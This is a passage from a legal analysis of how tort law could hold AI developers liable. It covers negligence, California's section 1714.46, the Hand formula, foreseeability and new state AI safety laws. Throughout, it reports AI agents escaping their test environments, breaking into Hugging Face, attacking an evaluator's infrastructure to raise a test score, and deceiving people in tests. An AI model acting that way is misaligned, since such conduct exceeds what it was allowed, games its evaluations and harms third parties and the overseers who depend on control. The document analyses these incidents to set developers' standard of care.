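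In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) considers a purely human standard too low because AI should outperform people at many tasks. He would call a system negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same type of activity. Suppose people carry out 9,000 of the 10,000 server migrations in a year and cause damage in 1% of them, while AI systems carry out the other 1,000 and cause damage in 0.5%. The combined rate is 0.95%, so a system that causes damage in 0.8% of its migrations would not be negligent. If AI systems later carry out 9,000 of the migrations and people 1,000, at the same damage rates, the combined rate drops to 0.55% and the same system would be negligent.

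Ramakrishnan objects that such baselines become circular. If nearly all doctors use one model to diagnose an illness, the profession's error rate is roughly the model's own, and the model will never count as negligent. Diamantis's combined rate is partly circular too. If people err at rate *h*, and a single model errs at rate *m* and does a share *s* of the work, the combined rate is (1 − *s*)*h* + *sm*. The model exceeds that rate only if *m* is greater than *h*, so the test is equivalent to the comparison with people that Diamantis considered too lenient. If the model does all of the work, the combined rate is the model's own error rate, which leaves no separate baseline for comparison.

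Ramakrishnan also objects that general-purpose models have no natural comparison group. A court could compare an escaped hacking agent with human security testers, who sometimes attack systems they don't have permission to attack. It would then have to choose between counting escapes per test, per hour or per agent, which matters because a developer can run hundreds of agents at once. It would also have to decide whether to compare the agent with other models, and if so whether they should have the same architecture, computing power and surrounding software. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to make these choices.

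How often an agent causes harm also doesn't measure the size of the harm. In the mass-outage case, the research agent might corrupt software less often than a human engineer but cause far greater damage when it does. Under a standard based on the number of incidents, that agent would count as reasonable.

### The developer's own fault

Ramakrishnan concludes that the court should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, since an agent's behaviour can be a poor guide to that. Suppose a model wrongly tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made up the answer, it resembles a careless adviser. But if the answer came from a database its developer supplied, the model may have had no indication that it was wrong. The "employee" would then be blameless, even though the developer may have been negligent.

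A claimant could bring both kinds of claim, but Ramakrishnan thinks adding vicarious liability could distort developers' choices. For example, a developer could try to prevent misuse of a model's hacking skills by training the model to refuse suspicious requests, or by verifying users' identities and giving approved users a model that rarely refuses. If the developer were liable for the model's own "negligence", it would have a reason to prefer refusal training, even when identity checks would prevent at least as much harm.

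This argument is stronger against relying on vicarious liability alone than against using it at all. Most legal rules distort some choices, and a rule that does not require proof of carelessness is a considerable help to outsiders who cannot see how a developer ran its tests. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) sets out criteria that any such rule should meet, from good outcomes to realistic prospects of adoption, and finds that most existing models of vicarious liability fail them.

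Ramakrishnan concedes one advantage of vicarious liability. It could fill the gap that negligence law leaves for purely economic loss, for example when an AI agent defrauds someone. He intends his wider duty of care to achieve the same result without treating the agent as an employee. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known of the risk from the employee's earlier behaviour. A developer that has watched its models deceive people in tests is in a similar position, and it made the agent rather than hiring it.

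### California Civil Code section 1714.46

California has a narrower rule for cases where a claimant alleges that AI caused them harm: a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue as a defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Passed as Assembly Bill 316, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. The wording does not require a sale or public release, so the section should cover a model still being tested.

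The argument that the section forbids had little success even before 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won with it. The committee's main example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

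Business groups opposed California's AB 316 because they feared it would exclude ordinary evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly preserves other affirmative defences, evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

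| The developer's argument | Effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| "The agent acted on its own, so we are not responsible." | Barred |
| "We took reasonable care." | Allowed; in a negligence claim, the claimant must prove otherwise |
| "No competent team could have foreseen this escape." | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| "The victim had already lost the data in another attack." | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
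| "The victim had left its passwords on a public page." | Allowed, as evidence of comparative fault |

The claimant in a negligence case must therefore still prove duty, breach, causation and damage, so the section does not create strict liability. A developer that took all reasonable care but lost control of its agent would still win, because there was no breach. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make claimants' cases easier to prove. The section also does not make the agent an employee or treat the agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge, so LASST must still prove knowledge in its case against OpenAI.

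The statute bars a developer from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but the developer can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. A jury may treat the two arguments much the same way, though the second gets weaker with every escape that developers report. The statute may have more effect on how a jury divides the blame. It still allows evidence about the fault of another "person or entity", but an AI system is probably neither, so a developer should not be able to reduce its share by assigning part of the fault to its own agent.

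### Giving AI systems duties or legal personality

Some proposals would change the legal status of AI systems. The more modest ones give AI systems duties without rights. *Law-Following AI* (2025), which Ramakrishnan co-wrote with Cullen O'Keefe and others, explores how the law might treat AI agents as capable of committing legal wrongs in some contexts. This would remove the objection that an AI agent cannot commit a tort, but someone else would still have to pay the damages.

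Full legal personality would let a claimant sue the AI system itself. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes the personality of human beings, which the law recognises, from that of corporations, which the law creates to organise rights and liabilities. Proposals to assign liability through AI personality generally involve the corporate kind. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. No such status followed, and the paper finds that the law classes AI as an object wherever it has ruled on the matter. Idaho and Utah deny AI personhood by statute.

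The main objection to giving an AI agent legal personality is that it would have no money unless someone gave it some. A developer could set up a risky research agent as a separate legal entity, give it a small fund and keep the profits from its work. If the agent then caused a mass outage, the victims could sue it and collect the fund, but not the developer's own assets. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a similar warning that legal personality could help those who profited from an AI system avoid liability for the harm it does.

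A legislature could require the agent to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital. Roman law had a similar arrangement for slaves, who were not legal persons but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. As Mukherjee and Chang describe it, the master was liable up to the value of the fund for business connected with it, and in full if he had ordered the transaction. But a legislature that can require an AI person to carry insurance can require the same of the developer, without also capping what the developer owes.

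Mukherjee and Chang would instead use the agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A court would examine what goals the system pursued, what consequences it could predict and what safeguards it had, then trace those features to the developers, modifiers and users who shaped them. If an agent escaped a test, for example, a log might show that it had recognised it was leaving the test environment and that nothing was in place to stop it or alert anyone. The log would be good evidence of which safeguards the engineers had failed to build, but little evidence of what they intended.

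## Negligence: what reasonable care requires of a developer

A victim may be able to learn from an escaped agent's log which safeguards its developer left out. To win a negligence claim, the victim must also show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that a reasonable developer would have had those safeguards.

### Duty to strangers

The modern duty of care towards strangers owes much to *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman fell ill after finding what she said was a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. A friend had bought the bottle, so she had no contract to sue under. The House of Lords let her sue the manufacturer because people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone they can foresee their conduct will closely and directly affect. US law has a similar rule for physical harm. A developer that tests a hacking agent on a network with a route to the internet can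 foresee harm to the owner of any computer the agent might reach, even if it cannot identify that owner in advance.

The closest precedent Ramakrishnan cites for the stolen model is *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens, a newspaper photo editor, died in the anthrax attacks of 2001, and his widow alleged that the anthrax came from a US Army laboratory with poor security. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory working with such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to stop people from stealing and spreading it. A court could treat the weights of a dangerous model the same way. The developer could reply that anthrax is lethal in anyone's hands, whereas most uses of a stolen model are harmless. That reply is weak if the developer kept the model private because its tests had shown how dangerous it was.

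A developer that posts a model for download is more likely to owe no duty of care at all. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, even though some unlicensed drivers will foreseeably hurt people. Judges make such rulings for public policy reasons, to keep juries from second-guessing ordinary commerce. They probably would not see the release of a model that can be used to attack hospitals as ordinary commerce.

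### Financial and emotional loss

Negligence law gives much less protection to people who lose only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's books, and a lender that relied on those books lost money when the company failed. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because the lender had no contract or similar relationship with the accountants. One reason for the rule is that a single careless act can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. California's Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in 2019, when it rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes.

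The rule would let some victims of a mass outage sue but not others. A patient injured because a hospital's systems are down can sue for that injury. A shop that cannot take payments for three days has probably lost only money. The position of a company whose files the research agent corrupted is less clear, because US courts disagree about whether damage to data is damage to property.

Similarly, a claimant can usually recover for emotional distress alone only in a few situations, such as being in physical danger or seeing a close relative killed. Ramakrishnan cites a New Jersey case in which vegetarians sued a restaurant that had served them meat by mistake. The court held that the restaurant owed them no duty to avoid causing emotional distress. If an escaped agent copied patients' psychiatric records, the patients might have no negligence claim for their anxiety about who had read the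 records.

Ramakrishnan uses a parrot to show how badly these rules fit AI agents. If a parrot trained by a famous stock trader escapes and says apparently intelligent things about the market, a stranger who buys shares on its advice and loses money has no claim against the trader. Under existing law, a court has no reason to treat a developer differently if the developer carelessly loses control of an agent that then defrauds someone.

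His proposed duty is meant to separate the two cases. It would require developers to take care not to create agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He deliberately keeps the duty narrow. A general duty to avoid causing severe distress could let users sue a developer for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to, as many had with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a general duty to avoid enabling fraud could make a programming teacher liable for a pupil's fraud.

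He offers several grounds for the new duty. One is that many developers promised governments they would guard against such behaviour, and he thinks courts could hold them to it. This stretches the usual rule, which protects people who relied on a promise, because most victims will never have heard of these promises. He answers that governments may have relied on the promises when they held back from regulating. A better ground is that the developer made the agent and its dispositions.

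The duty would help a victim whose only loss from a test escape is the cost of investigating it. Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could borrow the ban on unauthorised access from the federal hacking statute and require developers to take reasonable care that their agents do not violate it. The duty would help the shop in the mass outage less, because an agent that corrupts software by mistake, using permissions it was given, does nothing that would be a crime if a person did it. The shop's lost sales would therefore remain outside negligence law.

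### Breach and the Hand formula

The best-known test of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner was careless if *B* was less than *P* × *L*.

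Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the useful comparison is usually between a precaution's cost and how much it reduces the expected loss. Suppose a developer could isolate its test network for $2 million, and this would cut the chance of a $200 million break-in from 2% to 0.2%. Isolation would reduce the expected loss from $4 million to $0.4 million. That $3.6 million reduction exceeds the cost, so failing to isolate the network would be a breach. It would not be a breach if isolation cost $5 million.

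The same method applies to each additional precaution. In an example that Ramakrishnan uses to discuss insolvency, a developer faces a 2% chance of a $200 billion loss. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the probability to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs an extra $150 million and reduces the expected loss by $800 million. On these figures, a developer that stopped at the advanced regime would be negligent, even though it had already removed three quarters of the risk.

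The formula is much less useful when the possible loss is enormous and nobody knows how likely it is. Suppose the test in the first example also has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which isolation would prevent. This adds $100 million to the expected savings from isolation, almost 28 times as much as preventing ordinary break-ins does. Even a $50 million form of isolation then looks obligatory, but that conclusion depends on the one-in-100,000 estimate.

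| Assumed chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe | Expected saving from isolation, including ordinary break-ins | Is it a breach to omit isolation costing $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 million | No |
| 1 in 10 million | $4.6 million | No |
| 1 in 1 million | $13.6 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $103.6 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,003.6 million | Yes |

The answer changes when the probability of a catastrophe is about one in 215,000. Two sincere experts could easily disagree about whether the probability is above or below that figure, and experience would not settle their disagreement. If the probability applies to each test programme, a developer would have to run about 300,000 programmes without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the probability was below one in 100,000.

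Legal rules and practice can keep such numbers from deciding a case. US courts can exclude expert evidence that lacks a reliable method, and a guess about an unprecedented catastrophe may well fail that test. Juries also rarely see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A developer is also normally liable only for harm resulting from the risks that made its conduct careless. If only the risk of catastrophe justified spending $50 million, the developer could argue that the victim of an ordinary break-in cannot rely on that risk to prove negligence.

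English judges have dealt with remote risks without calculating. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. Batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in nearly 30 years, and the House of Lords found no negligence. But in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), the Privy Council held a ship's operator liable for a fire that had seemed very unlikely, because the crew could have prevented it at no cost by stopping an oil spill. On this approach, a court does not need to know the probability of a catastrophe to find a developer negligent for omitting a cheap precaution. It is much harder for a court to decide whether reasonable care required an expensive one, such as stopping a research programme for six months.

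### Precautions a court could examine

If an AI agent escaped its test environment and the victim sued, much of the argument would be about isolation. The victim's lawyers would ask whether the test machines had any route to the internet, whether they shared tools or passwords with the rest of the company, and who had checked. A developer can easily disconnect the test completely if the agent attacks practice targets on its own network, but some tests need outside software, and the developer must decide what to let through. Staff who turn off a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack have more reason to make the surrounding barriers strong.

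Monitoring matters because isolation can fail. The agents broke into Hugging Face on a Friday and Saturday, so logs that an engineer reads on Monday morning would have been little use. A court could reasonably expect an automatic alarm and a way to cut the connection without waiting for a person. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI would have to explain that delay, although the delay does not prove negligence.

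For the stolen model, a court would look at how many people could copy the weights, whether one person could do so alone, and whether the developer had screened staff and outside testers. It could also ask whether the developer limited outgoing data. A large model's weights fill very large files, so capping the transfer rate can stretch a theft from minutes to weeks and give the company time to notice. Defending against a well-funded state costs far more than defending against a disgruntled employee, so a developer might be careless for not guarding against the employee even if nobody could expect it to defeat the state.

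Staged access is a precaution against misuse after release. Anthropic has used it for a powerful model, and OpenAI lets users verify their identity to get access for high-risk cybersecurity work. These examples make it harder for another developer to argue that such controls are impractical. A developer that posts weights openly has to take its precautions before release, for example by removing the model's safeguards through further training and measuring what the altered model can do.

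The duty of care continues after an escape. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person whose conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce that risk, even if the original conduct was blameless. A developer that loses control of an agent through no fault of its own can therefore still be negligent if it is slow to stop the agent, warn the owners of affected systems or tell them which passwords to change. According to Porcaro, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident but disclosed that its agents had breached several other public services only a week later, after further reporting by Reuters. If one of those services had suffered physical damage in that week because it did not know about the intrusion, it could have argued separately that the delay was negligent.

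### What was foreseeable before and after July 2026

A court must judge a developer by what it knew or should have known at the time. In *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954), two patients in an English hospital were paralysed after an anaesthetic became contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Nobody knew of this danger when the operations took place in 1947, so the hospital was not liable. Lord Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that did the same thing after a textbook had warned of the cracks would have been negligent.

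A developer in early 2026 would have had difficulty claiming similar innocence. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a computer worm escaping from a company's test environment as a plausible case of negligence. Kierans and colleagues warned in 2025 that an AI system could escape control or be stolen during development. A California law that took effect in January 2026 included cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk. It is generally enough for the victim to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if nobody foresaw the exact sequence of events. Break-ins are the obvious danger when a developer tests an agent's ability to break into computers.

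A developer could argue that the harm was not foreseeable, because these were warnings and hypotheticals and a company cannot guard against everything a researcher has imagined. This argument has some force for a developer that had seen no trouble in its own tests. It is very weak for OpenAI in July if the dates in the lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology are right, because OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet weeks earlier. Even if no one at OpenAI had realised this, a court could find that a reasonable company would have.

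After July, developers across the industry can hardly make this argument. Porcaro also cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, published the same month, in which a model under evaluation tried to break into the institute's own infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible test. Like the Hugging Face agents, it was apparently trying to raise its score. A developer now has to expect that a capable agent facing a hard task may attack the system that grades it.

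Judges may still disagree about what was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and note that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. This is more likely to matter for the modified model than for a test escape. A developer can foresee that someone will remove a model's safeguards, but a very wide range of crimes could follow, and a judge who values open release may be reluctant to hold the developer responsible for all of them.

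### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the alternatives partly because it applies so broadly. A developer must take reasonable care whether it is testing a model, storing it, lending it to an outside evaluator, running it internally or giving it away. Because a model's abilities are also very varied, he thinks specialised rules, which were designed for other activities, will keep failing to fit them.

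His other main argument is about benefits that the developer isn't paid for. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse too often, and many people with ordinary questions would lose useful advice. Under negligence, it pays only if its decision was unreasonable. Similarly, releasing the weights of a model that is good at hacking will help some attackers, but it could help defenders more. A court can weigh both effects in deciding whether the release was careless.

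This argument is much stronger for release than for earlier stages of development. Nobody outside the company benefits from a badly isolated test or an unsecured copy of the weights. Better precautions at those stages might slow research and delay its benefits, but that is a smaller loss than withholding a useful model from the public. A person could accept everything Ramakrishnan says about medical advice and still want a stricter rule for models that escape during testing.

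Negligence also leaves victims with nothing when the developer took reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer can be negligent for going ahead at all when it knows that a large danger remains. In the cases he found, developers have defended themselves by describing their precautions and have not argued that their models' dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. His answer does not cover small remaining dangers that were reasonable to accept, and a developer that runs thousands of tests will eventually hurt someone through one of them.

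### Proving breach from outside the laboratory

Critics of negligence also argue that victims will lose even when the developer was careless, because the secrecy that Kierans and colleagues describe prevents them from showing what happened inside the laboratory. In the Hugging Face case, the company could study the traces the agents had left on its own servers, and it published a technical timeline within weeks. But it could not tell from its servers how the agents had got out of OpenAI's test environment or what OpenAI's staff had seen.

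In a related criticism that Ramakrishnan reports, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin expect lawsuits over self-driving cars and similar systems to turn into expensive disputes about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can examine a developer's policies, its accident record and its managers' decisions without understanding the model's inner workings, just as they can judge a careless driver without neuroscience. This seems right for most test escapes, since a jury can understand that a network was open to the internet without knowing why the agent used the connection.

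He is less confident that victims will find experts to help them. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the leading companies. Many of the independent specialists used to work there, and some may still own shares. Testing organisations rely on the same companies for access to models, so they have a reason not to testify against those companies.

Once a case survives the early motions to dismiss, US procedure lets the claimant demand internal documents and question staff under oath. Even before that stage, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. An allegation is not proof, and a widely used chatbot attracts more journalists and former employees willing to talk than an internal research agent does. But the case suggests that a determined claimant can learn something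 about what happens inside a laboratory.

Ramakrishnan's second reform, a *behavioural malfunction* doctrine, would let a claimant take the question of breach to the jury by showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without any other evidence of carelessness. The idea comes from the rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upper window onto a man in the street. The man could not say why it fell, but barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone is careless, so the merchant had to answer the claim.

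In the milder version of the reform, the jury may infer negligence but need not. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety, or behaviour that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions for the model. An agent that leaves a closed test and enters a stranger's servers meets all of these definitions. The corrupted software in the mass outage would probably meet the last two. The doctrine would not help the victims of a stolen model, because the model may have worked exactly as its users wanted.

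The inference depends on the assumption that such events usually result from carelessness. Porcaro argues that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that no one can fully mitigate. If that is true, and agents sometimes escape even from well-run tests, an escape is weaker evidence of negligence than a falling barrel. Juries might still find for the victim every time, which would in effect make the developer strictly liable. Ramakrishnan accepts that his reform brings negligence closer to strict liability, but thinks this is acceptable because the behaviour that triggers the reform so strongly suggests fault. Whether escapes also suggest fault could be checked if developers reported how often they happen and what caused them, but at present developers have good reasons not to.

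### The incentive not to investigate

A developer that studies its own risks creates evidence against itself. Suppose an engineer writes a memo estimating a 2% chance of a $200 million break-in and recommends isolating the network for $2 million. If managers decline and the break-in happens, the victim can take every number in the Hand formula from the memo. The memo also shows that the company knew about the danger, which can justify punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, partly because Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger and its managers had weighed the cost of fixing it.

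A company can have a strong financial incentive not to study a risk. Suppose that an accident would lead to a claim for $10 million, and that the victim would win 30% of the time if the company had not studied the risk internally and 80% of the time if it had. The company's expected payment per accident is then $3 million without the study and $8 million with it, so the study saves the company money only if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than 62.5%. A study that halved the number of accidents would greatly benefit the public but still increase the company's expected payments.

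Ignorance does not fully protect a developer, because it is also responsible for risks it should have discovered, and a careful company can use its studies as evidence of care. But if a developer has not investigated a risk, the victim has to prove what an investigation would have found, which is harder than citing an existing report. Ramakrishnan adds that other dangerous industries have regulators who demand testing, whereas AI developers in the United States have had little of that pressure. The problem can also affect how a company releases a model. Access over the internet leaves records that may connect the model to a crime. The developer has no such records for a downloaded copy, so the riskier kind of release can be harder to trace.

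Existing rules of evidence give only limited protection to a developer that investigates an accident and fixes its cause. In US courts, a victim generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. This rule protects a developer that strengthens its test network after an AI system escapes, but it may not protect the investigation that identified the weakness. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report on what had gone wrong, although the bank had commissioned it through its lawyers. Because a court may order a developer to hand over a similar report, its lawyers might advise keeping the report short.

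Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not remove the problem, because evidence of fault would still increase punitive damages and evidence of causation would matter even more. He suggests that legislatures add extra damages when a developer harms someone and has either failed to investigate and disclose the incident or not hired independent evaluators. In the example above, the extra damages would have to be about $16.7 million to make the expected payment the same with and without the study, which is more than the original claim because the uninformed victim wins so rarely. He concludes that liability rules cannot fully correct the incentive and that the law should require developers to investigate under independent supervision before anyone is hurt.

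Kierans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of nuclear power and aviation. They cite research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry had allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. Aviation software, by contrast, must come with records that let an auditor trace it through its whole life cycle. Kierans and colleagues want the US government's voluntary AI risk framework to call for similar records of how developers deal with safety problems, including why they accepted particular risks. A federal body could enforce this through certification. They recognise that compulsory certification would face political obstacles, and suggest that limits on liability could persuade developers to accept it voluntarily.

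A compulsory rule deals more directly with the incentive to avoid estimating risk. If every developer must record its risk estimates, a careful company no longer puts itself at a disadvantage by making them, and a missing record becomes evidence against the company that failed to keep it. However, companies may write these records to protect themselves in court, with long descriptions of procedure and vague statements about risk. A useful rule would therefore have to require them to record awkward facts, such as the number of escapes, the precautions that staff proposed and managers rejected, and what each precaution would have cost.

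## How custom, safety laws and safe harbours set the standard of care

California already requires large developers to publish how they manage some risks, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. If an AI agent later harms someone, the developer will argue that it was careful because it followed the rules, and the victim will look for a rule the developer broke. The strength of either argument depends on the legal effect of the rule.

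| Legal effect | What it does in a negligence case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs compliance or violation along with everything else | A developer shows that it isolates its tests as its competitors do |
| Proof of breach (*negligence per se*) | Violating a safety law settles that the defendant was careless; the victim must still prove causation and damage | A carriage driver breaks a law requiring lights at night |
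| Complete defence | The defendant wins by proving that it took specified precautions | An Ohio business sued over a data breach proves that its security programme followed a recognised standard |
| Immunity | The victim loses even if the defendant was careless | A developer has published the documents that a statute asks for |

"Safe harbour" can mean a complete defence or an immunity. Without a safe harbour, following the rules is only evidence of care, and a jury may still find that a reasonable company would have done more.

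### Industry custom and broken promises

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. Radio weather warnings would have sent the tugs into shelter, but the only receivers on board belonged to the crews and did not work. Only one towing company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit nevertheless held the tugs' owner responsible in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), because a good receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. Common practice is usually a fair guide to what is prudent, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment.

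A developer sued over a test escape therefore cannot win just by showing that every major lab runs its tests the same way. OpenAI has said that all the major labs share its problem, but a victim could reply that they have all been too slow to adopt precautions. The comparison with radios is strongest for cheap precautions that already exist, such as an automatic cut-off for a test network. It is much weaker for precautions that nobody has yet made work, such as a training method that reliably stops agents from attacking outsiders.

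Custom is also an unreliable guide here because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they watch each other closely. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If custom alone set the legal standard, one company's lapse could lower it for all of them.

Courts usually let doctors set their own standard of care. Developers who asked for the same treatment would have a weaker case, because medical customs developed largely to protect the patients whom careless doctors injure, while developers' testing customs have had much less to do with protecting other people's servers. Even English courts, which defer heavily to medical opinion, have said since *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that they can reject a professional practice that has no logical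 basis.

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then use. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run hacking tests only on networks with no internet connection, and an engineer connects one anyway. The promise is good evidence that the precaution was practical and that the company understood why it mattered.

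A developer that breaks its own safety policy has not necessarily breached its duty of care, because courts are reluctant to punish a company for aiming higher than the law requires. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court rejected a claim based partly on the opera house's own policy for escorting people to their seats. It held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A victim could also argue that the developer undertook to protect outsiders and did so badly. Since few victims will have relied on the developer's promise, they would usually have to prove that its poor performance increased the danger.

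### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Three state laws turn some of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and much of the same wording.

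| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Duties before or at release | Framework; transparency report with each new model | The same | The same, plus an annual independent audit |
| Internal deployment | Framework must cover it; risk summaries every three months or on a schedule the developer sets | The same, but a state office must agree to a different schedule | The same, but a state agency must agree to a different schedule |
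| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Private lawsuits for violations | None created; only the Attorney General can seek the penalties | Expressly none created | Expressly none created |
| Claims under other laws | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

All three laws cover much of what happens before release. The framework must address the security of unreleased weights, the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. But a developer must produce a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and giving a copy to an outside evaluator does not count.

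None of the laws prescribes a particular safeguard. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and lets the government check their claims about it (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a developer can comply by publishing modest promises and keeping them. New York's law leaves slightly less room for this because the developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" each one.

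According to BillTrack50, the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A victim could have cited that prohibition as a legal standard of safety, although only for released models, but the final version omits it. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

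The reporting duties also don't cover many development hazards. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, unless the harm reaches the catastrophic scale or the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer may not have to report that an agent escaped a test and copied a stranger's files, and the developer in the stolen-model case might have nothing to report until patients die.

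### When breaking a safety law proves negligence

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without lights died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that driving without the lights the law required was negligence in itself. The modern rule has two main conditions. The accident must be of the kind the law was meant to prevent, and the victim must be among the people it was meant to protect. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed a customer's sheep overboard. The customer lost the case because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading.

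California, New York and Illinois give different weight to the violation of a safety law. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. In New York, violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se. In Illinois, a violation is evidence of negligence, but the jury can still find that the defendant was not negligent.

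All three laws require a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that breaks its framework also breaks the statute. This could give a victim in New York a way around *Gilson*, because the developer's promise is no longer only an internal rule. The developer would reply that a duty each company writes for itself is too variable to be a legal standard of care. A court might accept this argument for a promise to "use appropriate security" but find it harder to accept for a promise to keep test machines off the internet.

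The more serious obstacle is that these laws are aimed at catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

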